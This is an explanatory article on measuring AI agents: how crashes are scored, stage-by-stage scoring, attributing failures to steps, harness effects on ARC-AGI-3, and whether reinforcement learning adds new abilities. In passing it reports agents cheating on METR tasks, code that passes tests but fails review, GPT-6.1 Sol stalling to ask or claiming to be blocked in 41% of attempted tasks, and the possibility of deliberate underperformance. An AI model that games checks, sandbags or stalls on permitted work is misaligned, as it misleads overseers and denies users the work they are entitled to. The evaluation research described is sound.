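Several benchmarks from 2026 have rules for failures that the agent didn't cause. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests agents on electrical engineering problems. Its software retries a run after a dropped connection or an exhausted usage quota, but never because the agent gave a bad answer or none at all. Retrying because of the agent's own failures would give it extra attempts and inflate its score. The paper reports results with and without the retries.

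*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) leaves infrastructure failures out of the score and reports what share of the test was completed. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a test of office assistants, also leaves out tasks if the harness fails before any of that day's tasks have been scored, but it counts a task as zero if the harness fails while the agent is carrying it out.

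These choices can change a score by several points. Suppose an agent attempts 120 tasks, passes 60, fails 50 and loses 10 to crashes. Its score is 50% if the crashes count as failures and about 55% if the evaluator leaves them out. Retrying the crashed tasks would also give about 55% if crashes were equally likely on every task. But longer runs have more time to crash, so leaving crashes out tends to remove the harder tasks.

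Reading failures across several agents can reveal problems that no rule was written to catch. When three agents failed one of Trashchenkov's tasks in exactly the same way, he inspected the task and found that they had correctly located a fault in a power network and that his grading program was wrong. His reference solution contained the same mistake, so his checks had missed it. But agents can also all fail a sound task, as they did with one about scheduling energy storage.

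Some runs produce an answer without seriously engaging with the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a genuine attempt only if its score beats that of a trivial answer by a set margin. Among genuine attempts at four scientific tasks, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same set-up. The threshold can be applied without reading the record, but it also excludes runs in which the agent tried hard and did very badly.

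### Scoring each stage separately

A benchmark can locate many failures without a reviewer if it scores the stages of a task separately. In AutoBuddy, the agent isn't told what to do. It reads a simulated employee's messages, calendar and files, and lists the work that the employee still owes. It then attempts each correctly identified task in a fresh session, and a program checks what it actually changed. Chen and colleagues tested 17 models three times each on 120 tasks. Here are four of them:

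| Model | Share of tasks found | Average score on tasks found | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.3% | 0.471 | 0.234 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost most of its points before it started work, because it failed to find half of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly all of them, but it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked in 41% of those it attempted, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5. Each model's execution score covers only the tasks it found, so the scores don't rank the models fairly. Haiku's 0.471, for example, covers half of the tasks, and those may be easier than the rest.

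GPT-6.1 Sol also shows how much METR's classes can affect a score. METR's guidelines list waiting for confirmation as a spurious failure, and 71% of the points GPT-6.1 Sol lost came from stopping to ask. Counting all of those cases as successes would raise its overall score from 0.541 to about 0.87. That is well above any model's actual score in the test, though the other models would also gain something from the same rule.

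Opus 5.5 got full marks on all nine attempts at three tasks where GPT-6.1 Sol always stopped to ask a question, so the tasks can be completed without asking. This does not show that GPT-6.1 Sol could complete them. An evaluator could find out by telling it to proceed without asking and running the tasks again.

Stage scores can also lead evaluators to blame the wrong ability. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 37 physics tasks on virtual laboratory instruments, which mostly replay data from real experiments. The agents had to take measurements and then analyse them, for example to find the temperature at which a material stops superconducting. Across ten combinations of model and harness, the agents met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement but only 28–46% of those for analysis. Errors in operating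 the instruments accounted for only about 1.5% of the missing points.

The agents did better at running experiments than at analysis, but much of their apparent weakness in analysis came from having to do it at the end of a measurement session. When Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with clean data and no instruments to operate, the share of analysis criteria met rose by an average of 26 percentage points, which closed about two thirds of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 46% to 79%. In the original runs, the agents may have collected poor data or lost track of details in a long record. The rerun changed both conditions at once, so we can't tell which mattered more.

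Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent has to check the facts before it acts. In its developer's harness, GLM-5.2 made the right decision 98% of the time when it only had to judge a proposed action, but it completed 12% of the tasks that required a chain of actions. Across the models, many failures began during the investigation, when agents stopped too soon or acted before they had the evidence. Once agents had the evidence, they usually carried out a single action correctly.

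### Agreeing on the decisive error

Researchers have tried to build programs that find the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as reading the record of a failed run and naming the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the program names the same step as the reference label. When several agents work together, agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the program names the right agent, even if it names the wrong step.

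People usually assign the reference labels, and their instructions leave room for judgement. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced a widely used set of labelled failures, told annotators to "allow for some subjectivity" and to name one agent as the cause even if none had made an obvious mistake.

"The step that caused the failure" can also mean different things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step, which would have avoided the failure if corrected, from the origin, where the run first left a correct path in a way that led to the failure. If an agent misreads a date at step 3 and books the wrong flight at step 20, the origin is step 3, but a reviewer could reasonably call step 20 decisive.

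People agree fairly well on whether a run succeeded, but they usually find it harder to agree on which step was decisive in a failure. On scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports agreement between 0.77 and 0.88 on whether runs by three computer-using agents succeeded. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators' agreement before discussion was 0.72 on which agent was responsible for a failure and 0.64 on which step was decisive.

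Agreement on the decisive step varies a lot with the type of task. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 in customer-service runs and 0.67 in longer coding runs. The coding figure overstates agreement because it excludes the 24 of 110 runs on which no two of the three annotators chose the same step.

AI judges agree less. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four OpenAI models to find the first mistake in the records of each of 57 coding runs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always named the same step, which may only mean that they are closely related. The next closest pair agreed on 21 of the 57 runs. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 independently read simplified pages for 30 failed runs and gave the same answer on 15.

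### Correcting a step and continuing the run

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the step caused the failure. A stronger test is to change that step and let the agent continue from there. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a program that replaces one step at a time and reruns everything after it to see whether the run then succeeds.

A single rerun can mislead, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. Suppose an agent still has a 40% chance of success after step 10. If an evaluator makes a change to step 11 that doesn't affect this chance and continues the run once, the agent will still succeed 40% of the time, and the evaluator may wrongly blame the original step. Comparing many continuations with and without the change addresses this problem. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that has the same agent choose the step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes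 shifts, though it validated the method only on synthetic cases.

If a person or a stronger model supplies the right step and the agent then succeeds, the evaluator learns where the run went wrong, but not whether the agent could have found that step itself. If the agent sometimes takes the right step when it chooses again, the original choice was an execution error. If it never does in many attempts, the step may be beyond its ability.

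Shen and colleagues measured where failed runs went wrong by restoring the agent to successive points in a run, letting it continue many times from each point without correcting anything, and recording how often it succeeded. If its chance of success is 60% after step 14 and 10% after step 15, it lost most of that chance at step 15, even if the step looks reasonable in the record.

They chose tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the agent, a Qwen model, passed between two and six times in eight. If those passes were genuine, the agent was capable of every task, and every failure they studied was an execution error. Checking a label this way takes a lot of compute, because the 47 failed runs needed an average of 331 continuations each.

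The AI judges' labels matched the measurements poorly. Of the 162 steps the four judges named, only 7 fell where the agent's chance of success dropped most. Another 67 came earlier and 88 came later, including 43 after the run was practically lost. When Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the named steps directly, 64 showed no drop. The human annotator did somewhat better, but 5 of the 10 human-labeled steps tested also showed no drop.

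Some small drops may have been missed. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, a true drop from 50% to 40% would show up as no drop about a third of the time. But the labels were also of little use in practice. Shen and colleagues estimated that abandoning a run and starting again based on the measurements would raise the agent's success rate from 44% to 57%, while doing so at a judge's label would lower it by 3 to 8 points.

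These tests work only if the evaluator can restore the run exactly. Shen and colleagues rejected about a quarter of the runs they tried to replay because the results didn't match the originals. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how a mismatch can go unnoticed. In their experiment, tools failed at random and a fixed program chose the actions. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20%.

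The saved files left out the position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool would fail. Saving that position removed every difference. None of the differences had changed the final result of a task, and no AI model was involved, so the experiment doesn't show how often such faults would spoil a real attribution. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier step should report how closely the restored runs matched the original. None of the methods they reviewed included such a report.

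### Excused failures and unchecked successes

The main bias in reading records is the same as in audits of faulty tasks: checking only the failures inflates the score. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how large the effect can be. Besides reviewing failures, METR used a program based on GPT-5 to screen 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed 14 and marked them as failures. These are the 50% horizons under each combination of choices:

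| | All tasks | Without the seven problem tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating runs count as failures | 2h 42m | 3h 28m |
| Cheating runs count as successes | About 3h 50m | About 5h 15m |

Correcting for the unfair failures without checking the successes would have given an estimate of about 5 hours 15 minutes, roughly 50% longer than the 3 hours 28 minutes estimated with both corrections. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because METR looked for faulty tasks only among the failed runs, which it called "a highly biased procedure". It would therefore have kept any task that wrongly accepted bad work.

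A success can also be undeserved without any cheating. When METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, the code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Lin and colleagues would fail an agent that refunded the right charge without first checking that the charge was a duplicate, but a grader that looked only at the final account would pass the agent.

METR's 2024 guidelines deliberately made it harder to overturn a success than a failure. Evaluators could alter and rerun a task that seemed too easy only if it had a clear bug or if people found it significantly easier than before. METR worried that a developer might dismiss inconvenient successes as spurious to make a dangerous model look safe. Overstating ability is the safer mistake when testing whether a model is dangerous, but the worse one when a company is deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised.

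Reviewers who know that a run failed may also find a mistake that had nothing to do with the failure. To check for this, Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful runs into the failures without telling the judges. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each reported a mistake in eight of the ten, while the human annotator did so in one.

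## Testing a supposed limit with better tools, larger budgets or more training

A reviewer who blames the harness for a failed run can test that explanation by repairing the harness and running the task again, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how it responds). If the system now passes, the weights were not the limit. If it still fails, the reviewer knows only that this repair wasn't enough.

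A pass is much stronger evidence about a supposed limit than another failure. When Epoch AI gave GPT-5 ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath, its score rose only from 25% to 29%, so a shortage of tokens explained few of the failures. That result doesn't show whether a different prompt would have helped. In the quality-control tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's errors persisted after one change to the instructions but became much rarer after another. An evaluator who reports a ceiling after tests like these should list the changes they tried, because the ceiling has been tested only against those changes.

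A system that failed a task and then passes it with a new tool might have passed on a second attempt anyway. To measure the effect of the tool, the evaluator has to run the system equally often with and without it.

A model that underperforms on purpose defeats the inference from low scores, because its failures can survive any change of harness, budget or prompt.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

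ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Ordinary people can solve all the games. The score depends on which levels the player completes and how many actions the player needs compared with human players.

In September 2026, the non-profit that runs the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, along with costs that round to these figures:

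| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

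The harnesses differ in what they preserve between requests. A language model keeps nothing from earlier requests, so it has only what the harness sends back. With the Standard harness, Astra can keep notes it writes to itself, but it loses the private reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary so that the model can continue.

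ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% may be luck. Luck may also explain why, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. But it can't plausibly explain why the Provider Adapter scored 36 to 81 points higher at all six settings. Neither can extra spending, because the Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting.

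TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness and kept raising the reasoning effort would have seen scores of 54.8%, 59.3% and then 62.7%, and might reasonably have concluded from the shrinking gains that Astra's ceiling was somewhere in the 60s.

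Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells the service that provides these features, but the result is consistent with ARC Prize's own test of Astra.

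Better memory removed nearly all of Astra's shortfall, but Sol still scored less than 40%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Sol's remaining failures may be capability limits under the better harness, or another change might remove some of them too.

### Which score answers which question

The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other models under the same minimal conditions, in which a model has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. Astra scored 99.9% with the memory features its developer designed for it. A customer who will use those features needs the higher score, as does a risk assessor who wants to know the most Astra can do. The higher score also shows that Astra's weights weren't what kept it at 62.7%.

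When a harness is built for a particular game, one can fairly object that the score is partly due to the harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a known game with a hand-built harness and 0% in an unfamiliar one, so much of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to whoever built the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, keeps scores from such harnesses off the official leaderboard for models.

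The objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, whose features would help with any long task and contain no advice about the games. The boundary between a model and its harness also changes over time. Writing out intermediate reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and *ARC-AGI-3* notes that OpenAI later built it into the model o1. An evaluator in 2022 might have considered the technique part of the harness, but almost everyone today would consider it part of the model.

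ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools because the human testers could not run code.

### Better harnesses compared with more attempts

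Improving a harness usually takes many trial runs, and each run is another attempt at the tasks, so a developer can mistake the benefit of extra attempts for that of a better harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study led from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, separated the two effects. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out on the command line.

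Every method started from the same harness and had a budget of five rounds. In one condition, the system had no access to the unit tests that grade each task, so it had to submit the attempt it judged best or simply its latest. In the other, it could use the tests, and a task counted as passed if any of the five attempts passed. These are the averages for the three models:

| Method | How it uses the budget | Without tests | With tests |
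| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | Each attempt builds on a summary of the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | The model revises one harness for all tasks after each round | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | The model revises a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

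With the tests available, harness evolution scored 11 points more than a single attempt. That is weak evidence of a better harness, because five attempts with the unchanged harness gained 14 points. When Wang and colleagues allowed the evolved harness only one attempt per task, it passed 69.7%, about 2 points more than the original. They averaged two runs of 89 tasks, so a difference that small could easily be luck.

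A single attempt failed on about 32% of the tasks, while five parallel attempts with the same harness left 18% unsolved. If the passes were genuine, at least 14 of those 32 percentage points were execution errors, which did not require a better harness to fix.

Revising a harness can lower a model's score. Without the tests, GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7% after it revised its own harness. If the model still fails a task after such a revision, the evaluator learns very little, because the new conditions may be worse than the old ones.

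In games, however, revising the harness for each game did better than sequential refinement with an equal budget, with relative gains of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on a set of games called EdgeBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method suits these games because they are hard, unfamiliar and give detailed feedback, whereas the models could already do most of the command-line tasks.

### Why training is harder to interpret

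Training changes a model's weights, so if the model passes only after training, the training may have brought out an existing ability or created a new one. If a model solves equations correctly but writes the answers in a format that the grader rejects, a few dozen examples might fix the format without teaching it any algebra. If a model can't read a language and learns it from millions of sentences, the training clearly created the ability. Many cases fall in between, and the amount of training needed is a rough guide to whether the ability was already there. METR uses a similar idea in its failure classes when it considers whether a model could easily learn what it lacks.

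Researchers disagree most about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common version, compares each attempt's score with the scores of the other attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, none scores better than the others, so the model learns almost nothing directly from that problem.

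On hard problems, all the attempts in a group often fail. In a group of eight, this happens 43% of the time if the model's success rate on the problem is 10%, and 92% of the time if it is 1%. If the success rate is zero, training never has a success to reinforce. Training on other problems could still improve the model's performance on this one, because all of its abilities share the same weights, but most of the gains would probably be on problems it already solved sometimes.

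Evaluators can look for this pattern by comparing pass@k before and after training. For example, a model might have a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems in a single attempt and no chance of solving another 20. After training, it has a 60% chance of solving each of 70 of those 80 problems but can no longer solve the other 10. Its single-attempt success rate across all 100 problems has risen from 4% to 42%. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the original model would solve about 80 and the trained one 70. The original model overtakes the trained one at about 41 attempts per problem.

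According to *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised single-run success, but that the original models solved more problems when allowed many attempts at each (large k). Yue and colleagues concluded that training amplifies correct solutions the model could already produce, at the expense of rarer ones. On this view, reinforcement learning reduces execution errors without raising the capability ceiling, and may lower it.

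### Losing the rare solutions

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and 256 attempts per problem. He trained the model three times with GRPO on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on others from the same collection. The trained figures are averages over the three training runs:

| Attempts (k) | Original model | After GRPO | After GRPO with protection |
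| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

Ordinary GRPO more than doubled the single-run success rate, but at 256 attempts the trained model was 0.8 points behind the original. This is good evidence that the two models' success rates converge as attempts increase. It is weak evidence that training reduces coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, because the trained result varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. On MATH500, an easier set, training raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 96.2% to 97.2%.

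Zhou argues that the losses fall mainly on problems the original model rarely solves, between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, pass@256 for this group fell by 39 points after training. However, the paper's counts are hard to reconcile, because it reports an average of 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 in the whole set.

His remedy, which produced the last column of the table, is to protect such problems during training. A program samples the original model eight times on each training problem. If every attempt fails, it keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem instead of training it as usual. The result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow what a model can do. Xu and colleagues instead penalise wrong attempts more heavily than they reward right ones, and they also report better pass@k at large k.

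The rise from 69.1% to 73.0% with protection doesn't prove that the model can solve new kinds of problems, because the original model may already have been able to solve the extra problems on rare occasions.

### Agents that have to search twice

Mathematics problems usually give a model all the information it needs at the start. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pessimistic result also applies to agents that have to find information. They introduced PASS@(k,T), the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, with at most T interactions with its environment per attempt.

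The second number, T, matters for questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of this film?" The agent has to search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do both, however many times it tries, unless it already knows part of the answer. Evaluators can therefore raise k to measure how much retrying helps and T to measure how much a longer attempt helps.

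Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions in two ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and another by imitating worked examples. They then gave the original and both copies 64 attempts at each of 300 new problems. The agents could search up to five times per attempt, except in mathematics, where they had no search tool:

| Problems solved at least once, out of 100 | Original | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
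| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Questions needing two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Questions where one search depends on another | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the questions with dependent searches, reinforcement learning lowered the single-run success rate from 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained agent overtook the original at about four attempts and was ahead at 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. Neither agent gained much from more than two searches, so the training didn't help by making additional searches useful. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent to solve problems that the original could not.

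The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Among the questions with dependent searches, the trained agent solved five that the original hadn't and failed one that the original had solved. If each of those six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training didn't cover, the agent gained three problems and lost three, so some gains and losses are normal. "Beyond the original" also means only that the original failed 64 times, which would happen about half the time on a problem it solves in 1% of attempts.

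Their own explanation also points to existing abilities. They found that training shifted the agent towards strategies it already used occasionally, without adding much to the range of strategies. If so, the original agent already had a small chance of solving the "new" problems, and training raised the practical limit at 64 attempts without changing what was possible in principle. The practical limit matters more to most evaluators, but the two sides of the debate are partly arguing about different limits.

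The difference between the two kinds of training is better supported. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine dependent-search questions that the agent trained by imitation didn't, and the reverse was true of only one question. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The agent trained by imitation also varied its searches much less. In 64 attempts per question, it used an average of 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the original agent and 46 for the agent trained by reinforcement learning.

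### Why the studies may disagree

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, suggest that the outcome depends on how well the original model knows the subject. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the common digits reduced pass@k. On the rare digits, it raised pass@k at first, but with longer training pass@k fell as the classifier forgot the common digits.

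According to this explanation, a model has a lot to forget in a subject it knows well, such as mathematics, and this forgetting can hide real gains on hard problems. In an unfamiliar subject it has less to forget, so the gains show up in pass@k. The explanation fits both sets of results, and Nguyen and colleagues cite other work in which long training on unfamiliar tasks did expand what models could solve. But findings from a digit classifier may not carry over to language models, and even if the explanation is right, it is still hard to tell a success rate of zero from a very small one.

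For now, the safest reading is that reinforcement learning mainly turns occasional successes into frequent ones. In Zhou's experiment, ordinary training raised single-run success by 15 points but changed pass@256 by less than one point. Whether reinforcement learning also creates new abilities probably depends on the subject and the method. Both experiments with detailed figures used a 7-billion-parameter model, and neither shows the effect of the much heavier training used for today's leading models.

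### What a fair test holds fixed

Both versions of a system should get the same total compute, including whatever the evaluator spent on finding the better version. Otherwise the improvement may come from extra attempts, as it mostly did on Terminal-Bench. Training comparisons need the same care. Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same 200 questions and attributed the difference between them to how they learned. But one copy imitated 200 examples, while the other practised on about 16,000 of its own attempts, so the amount of practice may also have mattered.

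The final score has to come from tasks that played no part in choosing the changes. If ten harnesses are equally good and their scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer will on average look 4.6 points better than it is. Testing on new tasks removes this advantage and exposes harnesses that work only on familiar tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the harnesses their models had evolved carried over poorly to held-out tasks. ARC Prize tests leading models on unpublished games and doesn't let developers use those tests to tune their systems.

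Comparisons between systems also require equal effort on each. After Astra's release, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had made this comparison without the caveat. With the Standard harness, Astra still led by a wide margin, 62.7% to 7.8%.

Using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee equal effort, however. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it may put them at a disadvantage against models trained differently. Letting each developer supply its own features avoids that problem, but the scores then depend partly on how much work each developer put into those features. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of score. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol comes from the public games, which ARC Prize considers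 harder than the ones it used for Astra, so it can't be fairly compared with Astra's 99.9% either.
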